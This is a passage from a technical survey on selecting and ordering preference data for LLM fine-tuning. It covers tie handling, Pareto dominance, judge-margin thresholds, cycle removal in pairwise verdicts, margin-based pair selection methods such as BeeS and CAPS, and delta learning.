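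Comparing dimensions in order works less well with fractional grades, because exact ties are rare and the first dimension decides almost every pair. *SPA* (2025) adds a minimum total gap, the sum of the absolute differences on two dimensions. A response with grades of 4.3 and 3.5 can still beat one with 4.2 and 4.5. The total gap is 1.1, but 1.0 of it favours the rejected response. Counting differences that favour the rejected response as negative would avoid this.

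### Ranked lists and near-ties

A ranked list keeps the most information. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the Plackett–Luce loss for K responses combines K − 1 choices, so a list of three or more is more informative than any single pair from it. But a full list also includes the comparisons the judge is most likely to get wrong.

People also find close comparisons hard to decide. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The median share of ties was 11.4% across all pairs of models and 21.1% for pairs of nearly equal models.

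Finer grades remove ties but don't always reveal a real difference. When Melikidze and colleagues graded 60,829 pairs with whole numbers, 14.7% of the pairs had equal overall scores. None did when they used expected ratings calculated from the judge's probabilities, but the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher rose only from 75.4% to 76.7%. When the judge reasoned before grading, 11.3% of the pairs tied even with expected ratings, because the judge then usually put all the probability on one digit.

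Merging near-ties requires care because two responses can both be close to a third without being close to each other. With a limit of 0.2, for example, response A can be close to B, and B to C, even though A and C are 0.25 apart. One solution is to compare each response with the highest-scoring member of its group. If A scores highest, this puts A and B together and leaves C separate.

Ordinary DPO has no way to use a tie, so developers usually discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tests versions of DPO that give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data lowered performance with ordinary DPO but not with these versions.

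A merged group can mean that the responses are equally good or that their order is unknown. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, show why the difference matters. Suppose three programs are run on three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 is better than program 3 because it passes the same test and one more. Program 2 can't be ranked against either, because it passes a test they both fail and fails one they both pass. Treating program 2 as equal to both would wrongly make programs 1 and 3 equal.

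Leaving program 2 unordered avoids this. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3, and Yamashita and colleagues train the model to raise the total probability of those three. Under the Plackett–Luce model, with s₁ and s₃ as the model's scores for programs 1 and 3, the total is

p(1 above 3) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₃))

Program 2's score cancels out, so training doesn't push it in either direction.

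The same test, called Pareto dominance, also works on grades. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. In the five-response example, A dominates C, D and E, while B, C and D each dominate only E. This gives six pairs. A minimum margin of 0.5 also gives six, but includes B over D instead of A over C. A dominates C because it has a higher grade on all four dimensions, although it leads by only 0.25 overall. B leads D by 0.60 overall but doesn't dominate it, because B's grade for clarity is slightly lower.

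Yamashita and colleagues compared dominance with a ranking by the number of tests passed, using the same loss on a small programming task with 60 tests. With dominance, all 15 training runs reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. With the ranking by tests passed, training took longer on two of the task's three versions, and two of the five runs on the third never reached 90%. A judge's grades are less exact than test results, and a random error of 0.1 can be enough to stop one response from dominating another. Ignoring differences below about 0.2 would make the rule less sensitive to such errors, and B would then dominate D as well.

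### A full rule set from practice

Developers usually combine several rules. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, built preference pairs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a prompted judge graded them against a checklist written for that prompt. The checklist had essential criteria that any sound answer must meet and additional criteria for useful extras. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3, and the judge gave no, partial or full credit (0, 0.5 or 1). It graded every response three times, and the response's score was the weighted sum of the median grades for each criterion.

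The team then applied five rules:

1. The chosen response has full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit, and doesn't repeat itself endlessly or mix languages.
2. The rejected response fails at least one essential criterion or gets only partial credit on at least two.
3. The chosen response scores at least 5 points more than the rejected one.
4. Each prompt contributes at most four pairs, and those with the widest margins come first.
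5. Each response appears at most twice in the dataset.

Suppose a checklist has three essential criteria worth 3 points each and two additional criteria worth 2 points each, for a maximum of 13. A response that gets partial credit on one essential criterion and full credit on the rest scores 11.5 and can be a chosen response. A response that fails one essential and one additional criterion scores 8. It qualifies as a rejected response, but the margin of 3.5 is too small for the two to form a pair. A response that fails two essential criteria and one additional criterion scores 5, which gives a margin of 6.5 and a valid pair with the first response.

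The third rule favours prompts with long checklists because it doesn't divide the points by the maximum score. For example, a prompt whose weights add up to 4 can never produce a pair. A developer whose checklists vary in length could instead set the minimum margin as a share of the maximum score.

The order of the last two rules can also matter. If accuracy is the essential criterion, with a dividing line of 4.0, and the minimum margin is 0.5, the valid pairs in the five-response example are, from widest to narrowest margin, A over E, B over E, C over E, A over D and B over D. Taking the first four and then limiting each response to two uses removes C over E and leaves three pairs. Applying the limit while choosing the pairs skips C over E and adds B over D, which gives four pairs.

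Yu and colleagues tested the rules by removing or changing them and measuring the results on their own benchmark. With the full set of rules, training raised the model's score from 59.5 to 61.0. Without the distinction between essential and additional criteria in the first two rules, training lowered the score slightly, to 58.4. Without the limit of two uses, the score was 59.3. Choosing random pairs above the minimum margin instead of the widest ones gave 60.8, close enough to 61.0 that the difference could be due to chance.

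### Setting a threshold against human labels

The numbers in such rules are often guesses. A better way to set a threshold is to have people label a sample of responses and then compare their labels with which responses each of several thresholds selects.

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for SFT data that teaches models to understand implied meaning. A judge compared each answer with a reference answer and output "yes" if it was correct or "no" if it wasn't. The team measured confidence as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". This measure applies to a single answer, unlike the judge margin, which compares two responses. If the two probabilities add up to one, a value of 0.8 means a 90% probability of "yes".

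Two team members labelled 100 answers as correct or incorrect, or skipped them if they were unsure. They discussed disagreements until they agreed, and counted an answer as incorrect if either had skipped it. This gave 48 correct answers. The next table compares these labels with the judge's selection. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

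| Threshold | Accepted answers | Correct among these | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54 | 40 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 40 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 39 | 78.0 | 81.2 | 79.6 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 37 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 0.99 | 43 | 33 | 76.7 | 68.8 | 72.5 |

F1 is highest at 0.7, but Park and colleagues chose 0.8 for its slightly higher precision and fixed it before they trained any models. The choice hardly matters, since the two thresholds differ by only two accepted answers. With 50 accepted answers, the precision of 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The sample does suggest that 0.99 is too strict, since it rejects one more incorrect answer than 0.8 but also six more correct ones.

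No threshold in the table gives a precision above 78%, because the judge assigns high confidence to some of its mistakes. If a developer needs cleaner data, a better judge or a second one is likely to help more than a higher threshold.

Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. At 0.8, the judge accepted 81% of the correct answers and 21% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, precision would be 97% if nine in ten candidates were correct but only 49% if two in ten were. The labelled sample should therefore come from the same candidates that the rule will later select from.

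The same procedure works for a minimum judge margin. People compare the two responses in a sample of pairs without seeing the scores. For each possible minimum, the developer calculates how many pairs remain and in how many of those pairs people prefer the higher-scoring response. The lowest minimum that reaches the required agreement keeps the most data.

### Repairing contradictory verdicts

Overall scores always put responses in a consistent order, but pairwise verdicts may not. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a cycle, and no ranking fits all three verdicts.

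Cycles become more common with more responses, because any three responses can form one, and four responses contain four groups of three while ten contain 120. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used four responses per prompt and found cycles in 5% to 9% of cases, including 5.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten responses and an older judge, GPT-4o, and found cycles for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems.

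Hu and colleagues' method, PGED (preference graph ensemble and denoising), combines the verdicts of several judges and removes the contradictions:

1. Every judge compares the responses in pairs. Each verdict is an arrow from the winner to the loser, and the weight of an arrow is the number of judges who gave that verdict.
2. The method looks for an order of the responses that contradicts as little weight as possible. Finding the best order is impractical for large sets, so it uses a shortcut. It places responses with no wins at the end and responses with no losses at the start, then removes them from the comparison. If neither kind exists, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the start. It repeats this until every response has a place.
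3. It deletes all arrows that go against this order.
4. It ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

Suppose that three judges compare A, B, C and D from the example. All three prefer A to B, B to C, and each of these to D. Two prefer C to A, and the third prefers A to C. D has no wins, so it goes last. Among the other three responses, A has four wins and two losses, B has three of each, and C has two wins and four losses, so they go in the order A, B, C. The only arrow against this order is C over A, with a weight of 2. Once we remove it, three responses can be reached from A, two from B, one from C and none from D, so the ranking is A, B, C, D.

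The weights are essential here. If a single judge produces the cycle, A, B and C each have one win and one loss against the other two, and nothing shows which verdict is wrong. The developer can then ask for more verdicts or leave the three responses unordered.

With more responses, the other verdicts can reveal the mistake even when there is only one judge. Liu and colleagues give an example with five responses whose correct order is A, B, C, D, E. The judge gets nine of the ten comparisons right but prefers E to B. Counting wins would falsely tie B and C at two each. But every contradictory cycle includes E over B, so deleting that verdict removes all the contradictions and restores the correct order.

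Hu and colleagues tested PGED by choosing the best of ten responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. With three small models as judges, the chosen responses averaged 57.0% across five benchmarks. The average was 54.9% when the team combined the verdicts without removing cycles, and 53.7% with simple majority voting.

The team also used PGED to select reference responses for SFT. A 14-billion-parameter model generated eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team trained Llama-2-7B on the selected ones. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the trained model won 53.5% of comparisons with the original Llama-2-7B. The win rate was 47.1% after training on random responses and 50.0% after training on the longest ones. On three other benchmarks, PGED's lead over choosing the longest response was less than 2 points. Much of the benefit over random selection may therefore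 come from avoiding short answers.

Removing cycles corrects only random errors. A judge that always picks the longer response gives consistent verdicts, so PGED has nothing to remove. Cycles can also occur without error if the winner of a pair is the response that does better on most dimensions. Suppose three responses are graded on three dimensions, and the first gets 3, 2 and 1, the second 2, 1 and 3, and the third 1, 3 and 2. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two dimensions. All three have the same mean, so it is better to leave them unordered than to delete a correct verdict.

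## How large a gap to require between chosen and rejected responses

Published advice on the right gap varies widely, though a minimum margin of 0.5 is convenient. Some studies keep the pairs with the widest gaps, others keep the closest ones, and others avoid both extremes. Much of the disagreement arises because judge errors make small gaps unreliable, while DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

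### Judge noise makes small gaps unreliable

Suppose that every score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.42. If the developer has no prior view of which response is better, the chance that the judge has put them in the wrong order is

p(reversed) = Φ(−observed gap / 0.42)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In the five-response example, A leads B by 0.05, which gives a 45% chance of a reversed pair. A leads D by 0.65, which gives 6%. Keeping the risk below 10% takes a gap of at least 0.54. The required gap grows in proportion to the noise, so it would be 0.91 if each score had an error of 0.5.

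The formula assumes that large and small true gaps were equally plausible before grading. If most candidates are close in quality, a wide observed gap is more likely to be partly due to luck. For example, if the true gaps also have a standard deviation of 0.42, the risk at an observed gap of 0.65 is 14% instead of 6%.

Grading each response four times and averaging halves the independent error, which cuts the original 6% chance that the higher-scoring response is worse to about 0.1%. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all four gradings share. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 to the longer response's score, and the longer response leads by 0.20. There is a 59% chance that it is the worse response. If it still leads by 0.20 after averaging four gradings, that chance rises to 68%, because averaging removes much of the noise but not the bias.

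### The implicit margin and the weight of each pair

The second mechanism depends on the model instead of the judge. DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−h), where h is the implicit margin:

h = β × (change in the chosen response's log-probability − change in the rejected response's)

Both changes are relative to the starting model. The weight is 0.5 at h = 0 and 0.018 at h = 4, so a pair the model already separates clearly gets about 1/28 of the weight of one it has not yet learned. Training on a dataset full of clearly separated pairs takes as much compute as training on any other, but the model learns little from it.

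At h = −4, the model strongly favours the rejected response and the pair gets a weight of 0.98. Either the model has something important to learn or the label is wrong. The weight is the same in both cases, so the pairs with the most weight may include the most harmful ones.

At the start of training, h is 0 for every pair. To select pairs by implicit margin, a developer therefore needs a model that has already had some preference training. This can be an early version of the model being trained, a smaller model, or a finished model from elsewhere.

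### BeeS: keeping pairs with wide gaps

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) argues for wide gaps. When some labels are wrong, the rewards that best fit the data are closer together than the true rewards. If the labels are random, the best fit gives every response the same reward. Wide-gap pairs are mislabeled less often, so selecting them counteracts this shrinkage.

Their method, BeeS, combines margins from several sources. A reward model supplies an external margin, which is a kind of judge margin. For the implicit margin, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and left out the factor β. On UltraFeedback, the two margins barely correlated, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. BeeS converts each margin m into a rough probability that the label is right:

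p = (clip(m, L, U) − L) / (U − L)

where clip replaces any margin below L with L and any margin above U with U. For two sources, the combined probability is

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

The team set L to −2 and chose U from the data. If U were 6, two margins of 4 would each give p = 0.75 and a combined probability of 0.90. Margins of 4 and 0 would give 0.75 and 0.25, which combine to 0.50. A low margin from one source therefore lowers a pair's rank even if the other source gives a high one.

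The team tested the method by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs selected from each of three datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates (%) with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training pairs | Summaries | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
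| Highest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six cases, and pairs with strongly negative margins did far worse. High margins from a single source were unreliable. For example, pairs with the highest implicit margins gave the best result on HH but did much worse than random pairs on summaries. Training loss fell as quickly on negative-margin pairs as on high-margin ones, so a falling loss does not show that the labels are good.

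Combining the sources helped less in a larger test on UltraFeedback, where the team trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on a tenth of the pairs. The Instruct version's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.0% with BeeS, 29.7% with the implicit margin alone, 26.3% with the external margin alone and 28.6% with all pairs.

BeeS can also improve data produced by max-min selection. In each of three rounds of DPO, the Instruct model wrote new responses to 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt. Keeping only the 5,000 pairs that BeeS ranked highest in each round raised the final win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. Pairs with the widest margin under one reward model were sometimes ambiguous under another.

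Training on wide-gap pairs can degrade a model's output when β is small, because β scales the implicit margin and a small value lets training keep pushing the two responses apart. At β = 0.01, two epochs on high-margin subsets sometimes caused models to repeat themselves or produce garbled text. In one run, the margin kept growing while both responses became less likely, with log-probability falling from −400 to −1,400 for the chosen responses and from −600 to −4,600 for the rejected ones. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented the problem.

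### Keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend choosing pairs with a small gap instead. They use a finished DPO model and its SFT version to compute the implicit margin h of every pair, then keep the 10% with the lowest margins. They justify this with the weight σ(−h). Among pairs with a margin of zero or more, it is highest at zero, where the model is also least certain which response is better.

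The argument covers only margins of zero or more, but the method ranks pairs by signed value, so it first selects any pairs on which the model favours the rejected response. The calculation also uses a different model from the one being trained. For the new model, h is 0 for every pair at the start, so a pair that was hard for the first model does not begin with a larger weight.

The results are still better than those from random selection. The next table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates (%) of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model after DPO on pairs from four datasets.

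| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest 10% by implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The lead over random selection is about 1 point on each dataset. With 805 test questions, a lead of that size could be chance on any one dataset, but it appears on all four.

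The method did less well for training reward models. Its subsets beat random ones on RewardBench but scored below the full data on three of the four datasets. On the Skywork data, using only the hardest tenth of pairs instead of all of them lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4%, a loss the overall scores don't show. On this dataset, Qi and colleagues also tried keeping the longest 10% of pairs, which scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the hardest pairs. Length alone may therefore account for about a quarter of the hardest pairs' gain over random ones.

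Keeping even fewer pairs made the reward model much worse. Training on the hardest 5% of SHP gave a score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 71.1% for the hardest 15%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback gave 73.3%. The pairs with the lowest margins may contain the most wrong labels.

### Where to take the rejected response from

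The widest gap can also be a poor choice when every score comes from the same reward model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had each of four models write 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then used DPO to train each of the four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, producing 84 trained models.

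Part of the experiment was repeated for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
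| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 | – |

Pairs with a very small gap helped least, although none of the 84 models in the main experiment fell below its starting point. It made little difference where the rejected response fell between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Using the very worst response as the rejected one lowered scores by 7 to 11 points.

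The size of the gap can't fully explain that loss. If the scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of 400 responses lie about three standard deviations from the mean, so two of the pairings have the same gap of about five standard deviations. Pairing the best response with a response two standard deviations below the mean scored 49.1%, while pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with the worst response scored 39.4%. The worst response itself seems to be the problem, perhaps because it fails in an unusual way that the model rarely needs to avoid.

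This also explains why max-min selection gets worse beyond 20 samples. The expected distance between the best and worst response is about 2.3 standard deviations with five samples and 5.9 with 400. The win rate after max-min selection rose from 45.2% with five samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Training loss was lowest with the most extreme pairs, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

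Their practical rule is to take the chosen response from all the samples, but to reject the worst of only five picked at random. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples grew from five to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end. The worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that this is low enough.

The rule measures distances relative to the spread of scores for each prompt, so it does not protect against judge noise. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of four standard deviations is only 0.20, which could easily be judge error. The rule therefore works best when combined with a minimum gap in points. Max-min selection is less likely to pick an extreme outlier as the rejected response when there are only a handful of candidates from different models.

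### CAPS: setting both a lower and an upper limit

CAPS, the method in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), sets explicit limits on both sides. It starts from a written criterion, such as citing primary sources, and generates prompts where the criterion might matter. For each prompt, it collects 20 responses from a pool of models. Each response then gets two scores from 1 to 10, from separate judge prompts. The first score is for how well the response meets the criterion. The second is for overall quality, and its judge prompt leaves out the criterion.

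The first pair of limits applies to the prompt. CAPS divides the responses into those that meet the criterion and those that violate it, then compares the two groups' scores for overall quality:

d = (mean of the group that meets it − mean of the group that violates it) / pooled standard deviation

The method keeps a prompt only if d, the difference between the two groups' mean grades divided by the standard deviation, is between 0.5 and 2.0. Means of 8.0 and 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0 give d = 1.5, so the prompt stays. A low value suggests that the criterion is irrelevant, as with legal citations in a creative-writing task. A high value can mean that the difference is trivial, for example because some responses are in the wrong language. Coarse grades can also inflate d. If one group scores 7, 7 and 7 and the other 6, 6 and 6, the standard deviation is zero and d is infinite, although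 the groups differ by only one point.

The second pair of limits applies to individual pairs. The chosen response must score at least 6 for overall quality and lead the rejected one by between 1 and 5 points. On a scale from 1 to 5, that range would be about 0.44 to 2.22. CAPS also checks whether the criterion explains the lead, using

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the quality gap

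and drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. If the responses differ by 4 points on the criterion and 2 on quality, the ratio is 1. If they differ by 2 on the criterion and 4 on quality, it is 0.5, so most of the difference probably lies elsewhere. CAPS ranks the remaining pairs by the ratio times the quality gap, which means that it still prefers wider gaps up to the limit.

Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 of these pairs scored 68.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 66.5% after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs and 57.0% before training on either set. The evidence for the limits themselves is weaker. In a medical test, removing the limits on d lowered the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, from 45.3% to 44.8%, while a narrower range of 0.8 to 1.5 raised it to 45.5%. Each score comes from a single training run, so the differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues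 took the limits of 1 and 5 points from earlier work, including the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, and did not test other values. Xiao and colleagues measured gaps in standard deviations, so their experiment does not support a specific limit in points.

### Alignment potential: subtracting one margin from the other

The judge's margin and the model's own margin can give opposite verdicts on the same pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, combine them in a measure called alignment potential:

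alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

The external margin shows how far apart the judge's scores say the two responses should be, and the implicit margin shows how far the model already separates them. A pair's potential is the difference between the two margins. With an external margin of 2.0 and an implicit margin of 0.5, the potential is 1.5. If the implicit margin is 1.9, the potential is only 0.1, and the model has little left to learn from the pair. Advice to seek wide gaps and advice to seek hard pairs can therefore both be right, if "wide" refers to a large external margin and "hard" to a small implicit one.

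The absolute values matter when the implicit margin is negative, meaning the model favors the rejected response. If the implicit margin is −1.5 and the external margin is 2.0, the potential is 0.5. Without the absolute values it would be 3.5, and the pair would rank near the top. The measure therefore gives low priority to pairs on which the model strongly favors the rejected response. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to avoid unreliable labels, but it also leaves out pairs where the label is correct and the model's strong preference is wrong.

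Subtracting the margins only makes sense if they are on comparable scales. A reward model's scores have no fixed unit, and the implicit margin depends on β and on how long the model has trained. If one margin varies much more than the other, it will determine nearly the whole ranking.

### The most useful pairs depend on the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether a pair is useful by estimating its effect on other pairs. The measure, called influence, is

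influence = (average gradient on validation pairs) · (gradient on this training pair)

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. If the gradients for a training pair and for the validation pairs point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on that pair should also lower the validation loss.

The team trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After each epoch, they divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The loss on new pairs rose when they trained on the low-influence third. With the high-influence third, it fell and then rose, which suggests overfitting.

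Calculating influence took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model, so the team looked for faster substitutes. One was the implicit margin, whose correlation with influence was as high as 0.67. Another subtracts a pair's loss under a model trained on the validation pairs from its loss under the current model. The final method keeps pairs in the middle range of both measures and takes about 5 minutes instead of 10 hours.

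The next table compares it with other ways to select pairs from UltraFeedback for DPO. The values are length-corrected win rates (%) against each model's SFT version on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Selected by alignment potential | 80.9 | 71.1 |
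| Middle range on both measures | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Only the pairs that the middle range excludes | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The middle range kept 64% of the pairs and did best for both Llama and Qwen. GPT-4's scores helped only Llama, and alignment potential beat the reward model only for Qwen. The excluded pairs still gave win rates above 50%, so on the whole they were less useful but not harmful.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. The selected subsets overlapped more within a family of models than between families. Qi and colleagues found less dependence on the model. They used Llama, Gemma and Tülu models to find hard pairs, and reward models trained on the three selections scored 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0%. The selections may still have contained different pairs, so both findings can be true. If a developer has to reuse one selection for several models,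 it is safest to do so within a family.

### Delta learning: whether the gap matters more than quality

A pair can have a wide gap even if both responses are poor. Geng and colleagues found that the gap can make such pairs useful for training. In their experiment with weak UltraFeedback pairs, DPO slightly improved the model, while SFT on the chosen responses alone made it much worse. They call this effect delta learning because the model learns from the difference between the two responses.

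In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the training data, because the model learned that more sections are better. Reversing the preference gave 1.1, and pairs with three sections on each side gave 6.1. The same would presumably happen with any unwanted difference between chosen and rejected responses.

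In a more realistic test, SFT on 50,000 of its own responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO instead raised it to 64.3, with the same responses as chosen and those of a related 3-billion-parameter model as rejected, even though the chosen responses were no better than what the model could already write. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the average to 63.2.

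A proof for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, explains why this can work. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Both teachers make many errors, but the difference between them still points towards the correct answer on average. In a problem with many dimensions, the teachers' errors have little in common with the student's, so they rarely reinforce each other. Under these conditions, teachers that are right 60% and 53% of the time can improve a student that is right 80% of the time. Training has to stop in time, because the student eventually starts to learn the teachers' errors.

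To measure the effect of the gap, the team built 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen2.5 models, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. DPO improved Tülu 3's SFT model more as the average gap in grades grew to about 0.55, but wider gaps gave no further benefit. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same pattern.

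This is why a 3-billion-parameter model's responses, paired with those of a model half that size, could match the Tülu 3 data. Their average grade was 3.98, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's chosen responses, but both datasets had average gaps above 0.55. Models trained on the two datasets averaged 63.4 and 63.0, up from 57.2. Labelling the small-model pairs with GPT-4o instead of by model size gave 62.9. The two kinds of label agreed on 80.5% of pairs, so training worked despite a fair number of disputed labels.

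The quality of the responses still matters. When the chosen responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, much weaker than the one being trained, the gains were smaller than expected from the gap. Once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better responses added little. Training the model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse than before. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour. Melikidze and colleagues' weak results with pairs of strong responses fit this explanation.

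*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) and *Alignment Data Map* (2025) put more weight on the quality of the chosen response. The two positions are hard to separate, because improving the chosen response without changing the rejected one also widens the gap. When Xiao and colleagues kept the rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, better chosen responses generally gave better models, which supports either view. The 21 datasets separate the two more clearly, because they pair the same chosen responses with several different rejected ones. The results suggest that the chosen response needs to be about as good as the model's own, and that beyond this point the gap matters more. SFT uses no rejected response, so only quality matters there.

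### Disagreements that come from different definitions

Several of these recommendations use "margin" for different quantities. The threshold of 0.55 in delta learning is an average over a whole dataset, on GPT-4o's scale, so a dataset can meet it even if many pairs have smaller or reversed gaps. Xiao and colleagues measure distance within a prompt's own distribution, and CAPS uses points on a scale from 1 to 10. Using any of these numbers with another judge requires converting it and checking that judge's noise.

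A pair can be "hard" because the judge gives both responses similar scores, because the model being trained can't yet tell them apart, or because the model prefers the rejected one. Only the first describes a small judge margin. The judge's (external) margins barely correlate with the model's (implicit) margins on UltraFeedback, so filtering by one does little to select for the other.

Results still conflict among studies that define the margin the same way. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues got poor results from the pairs with the lowest implicit margins, Qi and colleagues got fairly good results from them, and Zhang and colleagues did best with the middle. This is probably because the three teams calculated the margin with models at different stages of training. Deng and colleagues' small model had trained on only 2,000 pairs, so a strongly negative margin probably meant that a label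 contradicted the general pattern. They also selected only about 3% of the pairs, while Qi and colleagues selected 10%. Zhang and colleagues' model had already trained on the whole training set, so a high margin could mean that it had learned the pair and had little more to gain from it. No experiment has yet varied these choices separately.

A developer can start with the smallest gap in judge scores that keeps the estimated share of reversed pairs acceptable, and require chosen responses to be about as good as the model's own. An upper limit on the gap is worth testing mainly when each prompt has dozens of samples. If a partly trained model strongly prefers the rejected response in some pairs, people should check a sample of those pairs before the developer decides whether to drop or prioritize them.

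## Training on the ordered samples

A ranking affects the trained model only if the loss uses it. SFT uses the text of the top response, DPO also uses its comparison with a worse response, and Plackett–Luce training uses the order of the whole list. Some newer methods also use the size of the gaps between grades.

### SFT on the top response

In the five-response example, SFT trains the model to reproduce response A. The training data no longer shows that D was clear and followed the instructions but was less accurate, so the model doesn't learn to avoid D's mistakes. SFT may even make D more likely if its wording is similar to A's.

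*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses with DPO on the full pairs. The two SFT models had length-corrected win rates below 3% on AlpacaEval 2, while the DPO models reached 9.4% and 5.1%. SFT did worse partly because it doesn't use the rejected responses, and partly because many of the chosen responses are not good enough to imitate.

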